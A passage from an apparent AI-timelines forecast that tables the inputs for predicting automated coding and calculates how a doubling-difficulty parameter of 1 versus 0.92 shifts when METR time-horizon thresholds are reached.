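| Time horizon | Present horizon and recent doubling time | The threshold horizon and whether later doublings get easier |
| Coding uplift | Present uplift and its growth, once someone measures them well | The uplift at which AC arrives |
| Revenue | Present revenue and its growth | The revenue at which AC arrives |

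Data could settle the shape of the horizon trend before the other unsettled inputs. In the earlier example, the 80% horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes four months. Six doublings would then take 24 months if the doubling-difficulty parameter is 1, and a little under 20 if it is 0.92. That gap is about one doubling, the size of the usual error bars on a single horizon. Measurements from several models might reveal the difference somewhat sooner, but only if METR can keep timing people, or at least estimating their times reliably, on tasks as long as 64 hours.

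By then, a one-month threshold would be less than two doublings away, so the parameter's value would hardly change the forecast date. A ten-year threshold would still be more than eight doublings away, and reaching it would take about 33 more months with a parameter of 1 or about 15 with a parameter of 0.92.
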